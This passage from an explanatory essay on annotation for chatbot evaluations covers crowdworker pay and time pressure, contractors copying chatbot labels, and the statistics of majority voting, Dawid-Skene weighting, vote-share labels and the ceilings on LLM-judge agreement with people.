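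Their median wage was $15 an hour, close to what HREF and the 2026 Prolific study paid. Part-time employees earned a median of $14.60, and full-time employees and independent contractors about $21.

These rates apply only to paid hours. Two thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, a quarter spent more than eight, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. The typical worker had 29 paid hours a week. At $15 for each of those hours, a worker who also waited eight hours without pay would average less than $12 an hour.

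Training was unpaid for 26% of the workers and 56% of the independent contractors. Just over half said they were not paid for taking qualification tests. AlpacaFarm, by contrast, paid candidates $6.50 for its entry test, including 50 cents for reading the guidelines. An unpaid test saves the researcher money, but it favors people who can afford to work for free and makes those who pass more eager to make up for the unpaid time.

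AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* found the same practice at the data company Outlier, where time spent on training and in meetings was mostly unpaid. AlgorithmWatch interviewed more than 50 people on four continents who worked for Outlier and its competitors, nearly all of them writing prompts or evaluating chatbots' answers.

Time limits probably damage labels most directly. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% of workers had an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One former Outlier worker had five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. That is much longer than AlpacaFarm's 37 seconds, but AlpacaFarm's annotators had much less to read and didn't have to explain their judgments.

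Some workers also lost pay if they overran. A worker at Telus, which supplies raters to Google, described having five minutes to check a video that could last three hours. A worker who took ten minutes was paid for five. Another worker said that tasks at Outlier expired at the time limit and then paid nothing, which gave annotators who were nearly finished a strong reason to submit whatever they had. More than 60% of workers said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because of the time allowed. That may protect accuracy on those tasks, but it leaves the longest and hardest items to workers who are willing to rush them.

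It was completely clear to 14% of the workers how they had to perform to stay in good standing, somewhat unclear to 50%, and very unclear to 36%. Nearly a third had been suspended, usually without pay. One worker who had used several platforms said the platforms did not explain why they had rejected a task. In these conditions, the fear of rejection that Ho and colleagues described can make people work harder without knowing what to improve. It may also discourage unusual but honest answers.

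Employers don't always assign items to raters with the expertise to judge them. A scientist with a PhD said that their employer had recruited specialists in particular areas of biology but, apart from one task, gave them the same work as everyone else. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google had encouraged raters to skip answers that required specialist knowledge, but in late 2024 began telling them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who does this can judge whether a medical answer is clear, but may rate it highly even if it is wrong.

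All of this evidence comes from workers' own accounts, and nobody checked their labels for errors. Still, the complaints are what one would expect from the experiments. Penalties for slowness encourage people to read less, and vague standards make them guess.

### Annotators who let a chatbot choose

An annotator who is short of time can paste both answers into a chatbot and ask which is better. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) describes a project in which hundreds of contractors help OpenAI improve ChatGPT. They read a real user's prompt, summarize what the user wants, and rate and critique several answers. The work is much like that in a comparison study, although it produces training data rather than a public ranking.

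Eight days later, Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that companies supplying OpenAI with contractors had dismissed several for using AI. Three contractors said that the rules forbade it. One said that it happened all the time and that, in a group of thousands, the companies had caught "tons" of people. This account suggests that the problem is common, but it doesn't give a rate and leaves out anyone who wasn't caught. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

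One contractor who had lost their job found no joy in the work and admitted using AI, saying they had "just needed a little boost". Another, who had trained models for various companies, said they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. Control items can catch both habits, but not someone who copies a good chatbot, because the chatbot will pass them.

The companies' reviewers look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI, and work finished very quickly. An internal document tells them not to rely on AI-detection software and to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. These signs help with written critiques, but a preference label is just a click, with no wording to examine and timing that is easy to fake.

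Annotators have a strong financial incentive to copy a language model's answers. AlpacaEval puts the cost of one comparison by its GPT-4 judge at about 1.4 cents, while AlpacaFarm's annotators earned 25 cents. The judge matched the majority of AlpacaFarm's annotators 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a typical annotator. An annotator who copied its answers would have earned more per hour and, under a rule that rewards agreement with others, would have seemed like one of the better workers.

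Copied labels make it harder to check LLM judges, because the "human" labels then partly come from a similar program. Suppose two honest annotators agree 65% of the time, and an honest annotator agrees with a judge or any other chatbot 65% of the time too. Suppose also that the chatbots annotators consult agree with the judge, and with each other, 90% of the time. If a share *q* of the labels is copied, then

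agreement between annotators = 0.65 + 0.25*q*²

agreement between annotators and the judge = 0.65 + 0.25*q*

The first formula has *q*² because copying raises agreement between two annotators only if both copy, whereas it raises agreement with the judge if either copies.

| Share of labels copied | Two annotators agree | Annotator and judge agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 65% |
| 20% | 66% | 70% |
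| 40% | 69% | 75% |

When 40% of the labels are copied, the judge seems to match people noticeably better than people match each other, even though the judge has not improved. Researchers who looked only at agreement between annotators would see it rise by four points and might credit good instructions.

The same pattern can arise even when annotators don't copy from a chatbot. A judge that always picks the more popular answer will match a random person more often than a second random person would. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues found that their LLM judges agreed with annotators 59.0% of the time, while annotators agreed with each other 47.4% of the time. Nothing suggests that those annotators used a chatbot, and part of the gap came from people choosing "about the same" far more often than the judges did. But the agreement figures alone can't rule out copying.

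Copied labels can also bias a ranking. AlpacaEval warns that an LLM judge may favor long answers and chatbots trained on the judge model's output. If annotators consult that model, their labels will reflect the same biases, and comparing the judge with those labels will make its biases look like human preferences.

Researchers can reduce the temptation by paying for time, setting realistic limits and not rewarding agreement. To detect copying, they can include items that current chatbots judge wrongly but a careful person gets right. The integer problem would have worked in 2023, when GPT-4 chose the wrong answer. An annotator who repeatedly makes the same mistakes as one chatbot, and few other mistakes, has probably been copying it. Researchers have to keep replacing these items because newer chatbots no longer make the old mistakes.

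## What majority voting repairs and what it hides

Even careful, well-paid annotators make mistakes, so many studies collect several labels for each item and keep only the majority label. This works well when annotators make different mistakes, because the others can outvote whoever is wrong, but it can't correct a mistake that most annotators share. When annotators simply prefer different answers, nobody is mistaken, and the majority label only shows which preference is more common.

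### How much accuracy a majority adds

Suppose one answer in each pair is better, and each annotator picks it with probability 0.70, independently of the others and with no option to choose a tie. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with probability 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.147, for a total of 0.441. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

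For any odd number of annotators *n* with accuracy *p*, the binomial formula gives

P(majority is right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *pᵏ* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The sum runs over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* annotators are right. The sum is 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837 for five annotators and 0.874 for seven. Each extra pair of annotators adds less than the one before.

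Sameki, Lai and colleagues (2019) used the same formula in *BUOCA*, a method for deciding how many crowdworkers to put on each item, but gave every item its own accuracy, which changes the result a lot. Suppose annotators are right 90% of the time on half the items and 50% of the time on the other half, perhaps because only half the annotators notice a hidden error. Individual accuracy still averages 0.70. On the easier items, a majority of three is right with probability 0.972 and a majority of five with probability 0.991, but on the harder items both stay at 0.5. Overall, majority-vote accuracy is only 0.736 with three annotators and about 0.746 with five.

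Researchers can't detect this from raw agreement. Two annotators who are each right 70% of the time on every item will agree on 58% of items. Voting helps less in the mixed set, but they will agree on 66% of its items because they usually agree on the easy half.

### Condorcet's theorem and shared mistakes

The idea that larger groups decide better goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. It also assumes that they are right or wrong independently of each other, and that all have the same probability, above one half, of being right. Under these conditions, a majority becomes more reliable as an odd-sized group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

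Comparison studies can violate all of these assumptions. The choice between a short and a long rent email has no correct option, and some annotators are better than others at checking facts. Independence is the easiest assumption to misjudge, because votes can be correlated even when annotators never talk to each other. This happens when the votes have a common cause, such as the same misleading evidence. For example, two annotators can both trust a neat derivation and miss the counting error at the end.

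A later version of the theorem allows for this. In a very large group, accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the evidence leads most people to the right answer, plus half the share in which it favors neither answer. For the set made up of half easy items and half coin flips, that limit is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so adding annotators could not raise accuracy above 75%.

Items that most annotators get wrong add nothing to this limit. In the last row of the table below, annotators are right 90% of the time on 60% of the items, 50% of the time on another 20%, and only 30% of the time on the remaining 20%. Their average accuracy is again 0.70.

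| Items | One annotator | Three | Five | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 1.00 |
| Half easy, half coin flips | 0.70 | 0.736 | 0.746 | 0.75 |
| Some misleading | 0.70 | 0.726 | 0.727 | 0.70 |

When some items are misleading, a majority vote from a small panel is slightly more accurate than a single annotator, but a vote from a very large panel is not. The very large panel gets almost all the easy items right and almost all the misleading ones wrong.

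Voting can also strengthen a bias. If two answers are equally good but each annotator has a 60% chance of picking the longer one, a majority of three will pick it 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) found the same effect in simulations of people labeling subjective qualities, such as how toxic a comment is. Majority voting inflated the influence of features that weren't supposed to affect the labels. Asking people to compare two comments worked better than asking for a yes or no on each one, but it didn't remove the bias. Chatbot studies already use comparisons, so they have that advantage, but they lose some of it if they take a majority vote on each pair.

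### Odd panels, even panels and ties

According to Sameki and colleagues, researchers normally ask an odd number of workers, such as five or seven, so that the vote can't split evenly. Adding a second annotator doesn't make the label more accurate. Both annotators are right with probability *p*², and they disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), in which case a coin toss picks the right answer half the time. That gives *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*, the same as one annotator. Similarly, four annotators with random tie-breaking are exactly as accurate as three. The extra annotator still helps identify which items people disagree about.

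A study can get the same majority votes as with three annotators, but with fewer labels, by asking two and adding a third only when they disagree, since a third vote can't overturn a 2–0 result. If each annotator is right 70% of the time on every item, this takes 2.42 labels per item on average. Sameki and colleagues trained a program to predict how many workers an item needs, which cut the labeling budget for political tweets and microscope images by up to 49 percentage points without losing accuracy. The saving depends on how accurate annotators are on the hard items, because extra votes help most when each annotator is right perhaps 70% or 80% of the time and don't help when annotators are only guessing.

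An odd panel doesn't prevent splits if annotators can choose a tie. In the invented table of ten items used earlier, Ada, Ben and Cleo gave item 10 three different labels. Researchers then have several options:

- Record a tie. This is honest about the split, but it treats strong opposing preferences as if nobody had a preference.
- Pick one of the leading labels at random. This favors neither chatbot on average, but a second draw would change half of the labels that came from a two-way split.
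- Follow a fixed order. de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026), in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, combined the labels of eleven language models and settled ties alphabetically. In a comparison study this would always favor answer A over answer B, which is harmless only if the researchers have shuffled the answers. If the labels are the chatbots' names, the name that comes first in the alphabet wins.
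- Ask an adjudicator, usually an expert, to decide. An expert can settle whether 47 or 48 days lie between two dates. On the rent email, the adjudicator is just one more person with a taste, whose vote now outweighs everyone else's.

The choice of tie rule matters most for small, even panels. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared crowdworkers and experts in MultiPref, where two of each labeled every item. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items, so for about half the data the "expert majority" depended on the tie rule. Jha tried several rules and counted how often experts and crowdworkers picked opposite winners under each.

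| When two annotators split, prefer | Experts and crowd name opposite winners |
|---|---|
| A tie | 2.5% |
| Answer B, then a tie, then answer A | 9.4% |
| Answer A, then a tie, then answer B | 16.8% |
| Answer A, then answer B, then a tie | 29.8% |

Depending on the tie rule, the same labels can therefore suggest that the two groups almost never contradict each other or that they do so on nearly a third of items. The third rule in the table even changed the ranking of the chatbots. MultiPref's annotators chose B considerably more often than A, so a rule that gives split items to A overturns many results. A study that reports a majority label from two or four annotators should state its tie rule as plainly as the number of annotators.

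### Dropping the items that people disagree about

Researchers can avoid tie rules by throwing away every item without a clear majority, or every item that isn't unanimous. This makes the remaining labels more accurate, but it also makes the whole data set look more reliable than it is.

Keeping only the items on which two annotators agree would reduce 1,000 items from the half-easy, half-coin-flip set to about 410 easy items and 250 coin flips.

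| | All 1,000 items | The 660 kept |
|---|---|---|
| The two annotators agree | 66% | 100% |
| One annotator's label, or the agreed label, is right | 70% | 80% |
| A new annotator agrees | 66% | 74% |

The 100% agreement doesn't measure reliability, because the researchers kept only the items on which both annotators agreed. A new annotator would match the agreed label on only 74% of these items. On 38% of them, the two annotators chose at random and happened to make the same choice. Readers can't see this if the researchers publish only the 660 items. The safest figure to report is agreement on the full set, along with the number of items dropped.

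Jha's results include a real example from MultiPref, where two experts agreed on one winner and two crowdworkers agreed on the other for about 265 items. That is 2.5% of all 10,461 items, but 9.2% of the 2,885 on which the members of each pair agreed with each other. Jha used these 2,885 items for the main analysis because they need no tie rule, but warned that they are easier than the rest.

Dropping ties is more defensible in training data than in a benchmark, which will then mostly test easy choices. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) removes comparisons that its model predicts to be ties, because the training method needs a preferred answer. This leaves fewer training examples, but nobody treats them as a measure of human agreement.

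### Weighting annotators: the Dawid and Skene model

A plain vote counts a careful annotator and a guesser equally. Weighting them by accuracy would be better, but that requires the right answers, which are what the vote is supposed to find. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate both at once. It goes like this:

1. Take the majority label of each item as a first guess at the truth.
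2. Compare each annotator's labels with these guesses to estimate how often that annotator is wrong.
3. Work out the labels again, giving more weight to annotators who seem to make fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In step 3, the labels become probabilities. If an item has a 90% chance of being a win for the first answer, step 2 then counts it as 0.9 of a win.

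Suppose Dora, Emil and Fay label 100 items without ties. Dora is right 90% of the time and Emil and Fay are each right 60% of the time, but the researchers don't know these rates. They see that all three agree on 34 items, that Emil and Fay outvote Dora on 18, and that Emil and Fay are each outvoted on 24.

By the majority labels, Dora is right on 82 items and Emil and Fay on 76 each. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) gives the formula for weighting their votes in the simple case where each annotator has a single accuracy. A vote from someone with accuracy *p* multiplies the odds in favor of that answer by *p*/(1 − *p*). Dora's vote multiplies them by 0.82/0.18 = 4.6. Emil's and Fay's votes multiply them by 3.2 each, or 10.0 together. When Emil and Fay outvote Dora, the probability that Dora is right is 4.6/(4.6 +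 10.0) = 31%.

The method then estimates everyone's accuracy again, using these probabilities in place of the majority labels.

| Round | Dora's accuracy | Emil's and Fay's | Dora is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 76% | 31% |
| 2 | 78% | 70% | 41% |
| 6 | 77% | 64% | 51% |
| Final | 90% | 60% | 80% |

In the sixth round, the method starts to choose Dora's label even when Emil and Fay both disagree with her. By the end, its labels are right on about 90 items, compared with 79 for the plain majority. This improvement comes from the votes alone. Dora agreed with each of the others on 58 items, but Emil and Fay agreed with each other on only 52, barely more than if they had both been guessing. The most likely explanation is that Dora is usually right and the other two are sometimes right.

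The full model gives each annotator a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix, with an entry for every combination of true label and chosen label. This can reveal annotators who click the left-hand button too often or call close wins ties. MACE, a related method from 2013, assumes that an annotator either knows the right label or picks one without regard to the item. It estimates how often each person ignores the item, so it is well suited to finding people who don't read.

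### When the weighted vote wins, and when it loses

Gao and Zhou proved that Dawid and Skene's weighted method can succeed where majority voting fails. Suppose 10,000 workers label an item, and all but 100 are guessing. Even if those 100 are always right, the majority will be wrong about 16% of the time, and with far fewer experts it will be little better than a coin toss. Over many items, the weighted method can identify the experts and rely on them. An open marketplace where most workers don't read the items has a milder version of the same problem.

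They also give a case where plain voting does better. Half the workers are good at one type of item and guess on the other, and the other half are the reverse. If one type is rare, the method rates workers mostly on the common type, so it gives more weight to those who are good at that type, even on the rare items, where they are guessing. In a comparison study with 9,900 writing prompts and 100 coding prompts, it could disregard the programmers' votes on the coding prompts. A plain vote avoids this by counting everyone equally.

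The basic model accounts for annotators' error rates but not for how difficult each item is. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* argues that its scores won't unfairly penalize people who label ambiguous items. That seems too optimistic, since someone who gets more close pairs will match the estimated labels less often. An extension called GLAD includes difficulty by setting the chance of a correct label at 1/(1 + e^(−*αβ*)) (*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, 2026). Here *α* is the annotator's ability and *β* is how easy the item is, so when *β* is zero, every annotator has a 50% chance of being correct.

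The weighted method also needs annotators to label some of the same items, and to label enough items for it to estimate their error rates. Arena items usually have one label each, which leaves no other labels to compare. When annotators are good, the method may improve little on plain voting. De-Marcos and colleagues chose plain voting because earlier studies had found that, with 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators, it did better than complex models. Sameki and colleagues describe plain voting as surprisingly competitive.

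Simulations tend to favor weighted voting because their designers choose how bad the worst workers are. In *Confident in the Crowd*, Burke and Klein (2021) simulated a crowd that included people who were wrong 85% of the time. Plain majority voting got 71% of questions right, and weighted voting got 78%. Methods that kept adding workers until they reached a confidence threshold, then passed unresolved questions to experts, gained another 3 to 10 points. Some of that gain presumably came from the experts, who took no part in the plain vote.

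The more serious risk is that all these methods infer accuracy from agreement. If Emil and Fay had both copied the same chatbot, they would have agreed on every item, and the method would have given them near-perfect accuracy estimates and Dora a low one. Known answers help prevent this. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark of labeled videos, holds the labels of a trusted subset fixed and uses each annotator's errors on it as the starting point for estimating their accuracy.

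Checking annotators against known answers doesn't help with matters of taste. An annotator who prefers short emails in a crowd that mostly prefers long ones will seem inaccurate, and a method that weights votes by accuracy will then give that person less weight on every item, including the factual ones. A plain majority vote also discards the minority's preference, but it gives every annotator's vote equal weight.

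### A 3–2 split and a 5–0 split

The majority label is "first answer" whether all five annotators prefer the first answer or only three do. Someone who sees only the label can't tell which happened, although a unanimous vote is much stronger evidence that most people prefer the first answer. If every division of opinion in the population was equally likely beforehand, the probability that most people prefer it is 98% after a 5–0 vote and 66% after a 3–2 vote.

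This loss matters more because disagreement is often not error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted disagreements in preference data into ten categories and found that most came from causes such as vague prompts and differences in style. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) cites work showing that comparisons reveal how annotators divide overall but may not show why, because annotators can differ in hidden ways.

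A single winner can also hide how acceptable the loser was. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which can defensibly be dated to 1957 (for Malaya) or 1963 (for Malaysia). In the study, 20 people in Malaysia judged answers to prompts about situations where a person's culture, religion, language or region might affect the judgment. Each prompt had three answers, and three people marked each answer as acceptable or not. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers had majority support, so keeping one winner would have discarded at least one answer that most of the annotators accepted.

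That 79% is weaker evidence of shared views than it seems. Participants accepted about 65% of all answers. If they had accepted that share at random, two or more answers would have had majority support on about 80% of prompts. The study also shows how much a winner can depend on the tie rule. Answers in position A won on 57 prompts, those in B on 36 and those in C on 14, yet B received more acceptances in total than A. With only three votes per answer, ties must have been common, and the order of the wins suggests that A often won them only because it was listed first.

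### Vote shares as labels

An alternative to majority voting is a soft label, which keeps the share of annotators who chose each answer, so that a 3–2 split becomes 0.6 and a 5–0 split becomes 1. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each side, so two votes for the first answer, one for the second and one tie give 0.625. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) leaves ties out, which would give 0.67. Under the half-vote rule, two people with no preference and two people with opposite preferences both produce 0.5, so it is better to publish the counts as well.

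*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition for systems that learn from disagreement between annotators. In one task, systems predict the distribution of labels, and in the other they predict which label a particular annotator will choose. A majority label is useless for both tasks because it leaves out the distribution and the individual choices.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained two small language models to predict what share of people would prefer an answer. They divided 50,000 votes in two ways, with either ten votes on each of 5,000 prompts or one vote on each of 50,000. The models trained on single votes never saw a vote share. The researchers rewarded them with 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted share and *y* is 1 or 0 depending on the vote. If 60% of people prefer an answer, a model that always predicts 0.6 gets an average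 reward of 0.76, while one that always predicts 1 gets only 0.60. Predicting the true share therefore gives the highest average reward, even though each vote is only 1 or 0.

For one of the two models, Gemma-2-9B, the mean squared error against the true vote shares was 0.116 before training. Training on vote shares reduced it to 0.097, and training on single votes reduced it to 0.076. Both kinds of training also made the models better at picking the majority's choice. However, just rescaling the untrained model's confidence reduced the error to 0.084, which was lower than training on vote shares achieved. The votes came from another language model that the researchers had told to play various characters, so the experiment provides little evidence about how real people divide.

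Other evidence is mixed too. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a review of ways to combine people's views, reports that soft labels have improved predictions in several settings. Kaufmann and colleagues improved a reward model by using agreement to rank preferences by strength, but found agreement hard to use effectively as a soft label in the standard training formula.

With few annotators, a vote share is also very imprecise. If 60% of the population prefers an answer, the share among five annotators has a standard error of 22 percentage points. And a share is the wrong kind of label for a question of fact. April 20 is 48 days after March 3, so an answer of 47 is wrong even if two out of five annotators think it's right.

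### The reply that a benchmark needs a decision

Supporters of the majority label can argue that somebody has to decide, because a developer can release only one version of a chatbot and a test that asks which of two answers is better needs an answer key. Li and colleagues accept this, but point out that applying a threshold, such as 0.5, to the share of votes easily gives a decision. A benchmark could also use a stricter threshold, counting an item as decided only when at least 80% of annotators agree and reporting the rest as contested rather than deleting them.

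Researchers can't recover individual votes from a majority label, though they can always compute the label if they have the votes. For this reason, Jha recommends releasing every annotator's label, after having to leave out a data set that came only with combined scores.

Ranking chatbots doesn't require picking a winner on each item. If 60% of people prefer one chatbot's answer on each item, averaging the vote shares gives that chatbot a win rate of about 60%. Using the majority vote of five annotators for each item would give it about 68%, and using very large panels would give it nearly 100%. The same chatbot wins in all three cases, but only the first figure shows that two in five people prefer the other answer.

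## What human disagreement means for testing LLM judges

If three in five people prefer the long rent email, a judge that picks it will still disagree with the other two. Researchers usually allow for this by comparing how often the judge agrees with people with how often people agree with each other. But a judge can score above the human rate, sometimes by more than ten points, so a judge that only matches it may still have a lot of room for improvement.

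### How high a judge can score

Suppose a share *p* of annotators prefers the first answer to a prompt, and nobody can choose a tie. Two annotators picked at random agree if both prefer the first answer or both prefer the second:

agreement between two people = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

A judge has to choose without knowing whose label researchers will compare it with. It does best by picking the more popular answer:

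best possible agreement with a person = max(*p*, 1 − *p*)

| Share preferring the more popular answer | Two people agree | Best judge agrees with a person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two people disagree when either one, but not both, picks the minority answer. The best possible judge always picks the majority answer, so it disagrees with a person only when that person picks the minority answer.

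Researchers can measure human agreement, *A*, but they usually don't know *p*. On a single item, the first formula rearranges to (2*p* − 1)² = 2*A* − 1, so the ceiling is (1 + √(2*A* − 1))/2. A whole study mixes items on which people are more and less divided, and its ceiling depends on the mixture:

*A* ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2*A* − 1))/2

When two people agree on 81% of items, a judge can agree with a randomly chosen person at most 81% to 89% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread across items. The limit is 81% if people are unanimous on 62% of the items and evenly split on the other 38%, because no judge can do better than a coin toss on an even split. It is 89% if every item divides people 89 to 11, and 87% if half the items are unanimous and the rest all divide people in the same proportion.

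The two ends of the range are at most 12.5 points apart. If a judge seems to beat human agreement by more than that, the cause must be sampling error, different items, or a different treatment of ties.

When annotators can choose a tie, the lower end is still *A*, but the upper end becomes (1 + √(6*A* − 2))/3. If humans agree 63% of the time, the ceiling can then be as high as 78%.

### GPT-4 and the MT-Bench annotators

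Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with the MT-Bench annotators 85% of the time on the first turn, excluding ties, while the annotators agreed with each other 81% of the time.

| MT-Bench | Two people agree | GPT-4 and a person agree | Possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn, ties removed | 81% | 85% | 81% to 89% |
| Second turn, ties removed | 82% | 85% | 82% to 90% |
| First turn, ties counted | 63% | 66% | 63% to 78% |
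| Second turn, ties counted | 67% | 66% | 67% to 81% |

In the first row, GPT-4 could be at the ceiling or up to four points below it. Its four-point lead over people is also uncertain. The human figure comes from 479 votes and GPT-4's from 859, so the lead has a standard error of about two points, or more if votes on the same item are related.

The two figures also cover different items. Zheng and colleagues counted a pair as a tie when GPT-4's choice changed with the order of the answers, so removing ties also removes those pairs, which tend to be close contests. In a separate test, GPT-4 chose consistently on 98.8% of pairs between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but on only 67.5% of pairs between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. Counting ties keeps every item, and GPT-4 then leads by three points on the first turn and trails by one on the second.

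Zheng and colleagues knew that humans can agree with each other less often than the best possible judge agrees with them. In their example, three annotators vote A, A and B. Pairs of annotators agree 33% of the time, while a judge that votes A agrees with an annotator 67% of the time. This gap is larger than usual because the example starts from an item on which the annotators split. If two thirds of all people prefer A, two people chosen at random will agree 56% of the time, and the best judge will agree with a person 67% of the time.

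The study used the agreement between annotators and the majority as the upper bound for GPT-4, which was 90% on the first turn without ties. This figure almost certainly counts each annotator's own vote in the majority. When two people label an item and agree, both match the majority. When they disagree, there is no majority, and the study's rule gives each half a point. If two annotators agree at rate *A*, their average score is therefore *A* + (1 − *A*)/2, or (1 + *A*)/2. The same formula holds for three labels without ties. It gives 90.5% for the first turn and 91% for the second, compared with published figures of 90% and 91%.

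The 90% therefore adds almost no information to the 81%. Annotators who tossed coins would have scored 75% by the same method. A judge without access to the real annotators' votes could expect to score at most 89%.

### AlpacaEval's comparison with three people

AlpacaEval measures leave-one-out agreement on about 650 items with four human labels each. It compares each person's label with the other three, so that no one is compared with their own vote, and it compares each LLM judge with the same groups of three people.

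Its figures have a different ceiling from MT-Bench's because they measure agreement with the majority of each group. Suppose that, on every item, the same share *p* of people prefers the more popular answer. Three people will choose that answer by majority with probability *m* = 3*p*² − 2*p*³, and a fourth person will match their majority with probability *pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*). This equals the human figure of 65.7% when *p* is about 0.74, which gives an *m* of 0.83. An ideal judge that always picked the more popular answer would therefore score about 83%.

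The same assumption makes it possible to estimate how often each method picked the answer that most people prefer.

| Method | Matches the majority of three | Picks the more popular answer (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick the longer answer | 62.2% | 68% |
| One person | 65.7% | 74% |
| Best listed GPT-4 judge | 69.2% | 79% |
| Ideal judge | 83% | 100% |

On this estimate, the GPT-4 judge did better than one person but still picked the less popular answer on about a fifth of the items. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption, though. If people were unanimous on 31% of the items and evenly split on the rest, the ideal judge would score only 65.7%, the same as one person. GPT-4's higher score suggests that the real mixture is less extreme, but with 650 items the standard error of that score is nearly two percentage points.

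GPT-4's advantage over a single person seems to come mainly from consistency. In AlpacaEval, a single human label differed from the majority of the other three human labels 34.3% of the time. The same comparison among GPT-4 labels gave 14.6%.

The majority of four GPT-4 labels differed from the majority of four human labels on 28.4% of items. AlpacaEval calls this the judge's "bias" and defines the human value as zero. But a second group of four people would also differ from the first group, on about 28% of items if all items were equally contested. Most of GPT-4's apparent bias could therefore be due to chance in which four people labeled each item.

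Some LLM judges did no better than a person. The model behind ChatGPT in 2023 agreed with the human majority 57.3% of the time, which is less often than always picking the longer answer would have.

### What a score above human agreement means

Items that divide people give the judge an advantage over humans in agreement scores. When two people choose opposite answers, their agreement on that item is zero. A judge that picks either answer matches one of them, so it scores 50% on the item even if it chose at random.

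A judge can make many clear mistakes and still agree with people as often as people agree with each other. Suppose two people agree on 81% of items. If the judge matches them on a share *x* of those items, its overall agreement with a person is 0.81*x* + 0.095. That agreement reaches 81% when *x* is 0.88, and 85% when *x* is 0.93. A judge that contradicts both people on 12% of the items they agree on will therefore seem as good as a person.

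If an LLM judge scores above human agreement on the same items, and there are enough labels, it predicts a random person's choice better than another random person does. That is a good argument for using the judge instead of buying one more human label per item.

A judge can agree with human annotators more often without being correct more often. If most annotators miss a counting error in an answer to an integer problem, a judge that also misses the error will agree with them more than a judge that catches it. Once a judge is better than the annotators at mathematics, improving its mathematics further can lower its agreement score.

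The judge's mistakes may also do more damage than people's. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that human errors tend to be random, while a model tends to repeat its errors. Repeated errors can favor one chatbot. On 38 MT-Bench items comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, the human majority chose GPT-4's answer 53% of the time. As judges, GPT-4 chose its own answer 74% of the time and Claude 3 Sonnet chose GPT-4's answer 45% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on more items than Claude did (61% compared with 50%), but the win rate it gave its own answers was further from the human one. This example is only an illustration, because 38 items are too few to measure GPT-4's bias toward itself.

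### Judges on items where people agree

Elangovan and colleagues argue that researchers should report a judge's results separately for items people agree on and items they don't. They first tested this on MNLI, a dataset in which five people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge and Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement.

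| MNLI items | Share of items | Between people | Judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Across all items, the judge seems to agree with the majority slightly more often than people agree with each other. This advantage comes entirely from the items people disagree on. On the unanimous items, which have the clearest answers, the judge is well short of perfect.

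For MT-Bench, Elangovan and colleagues used only items with at least three human labels, which left few unanimous ones.

| Chatbots compared | Unanimous items | GPT-4 matches | Claude 3 Sonnet matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5 | 26 | 85% | 92% |
| Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 | 14 | 57% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 11 | 91% | 64% |
| All three pairs | 51 | 78% | 73% |

Elangovan and colleagues conclude that LLM judges only appear to approximate the human majority, because a judge that did would be close to perfect on unanimous items. This conclusion is too strong for preferences. The annotators agree perfectly on those items only because the researchers selected items with perfect agreement, and a new person would not always match them. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three annotators will be unanimous 52% of the time, and a fourth will agree with them only 79% of the time,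 about as often as GPT-4 did.

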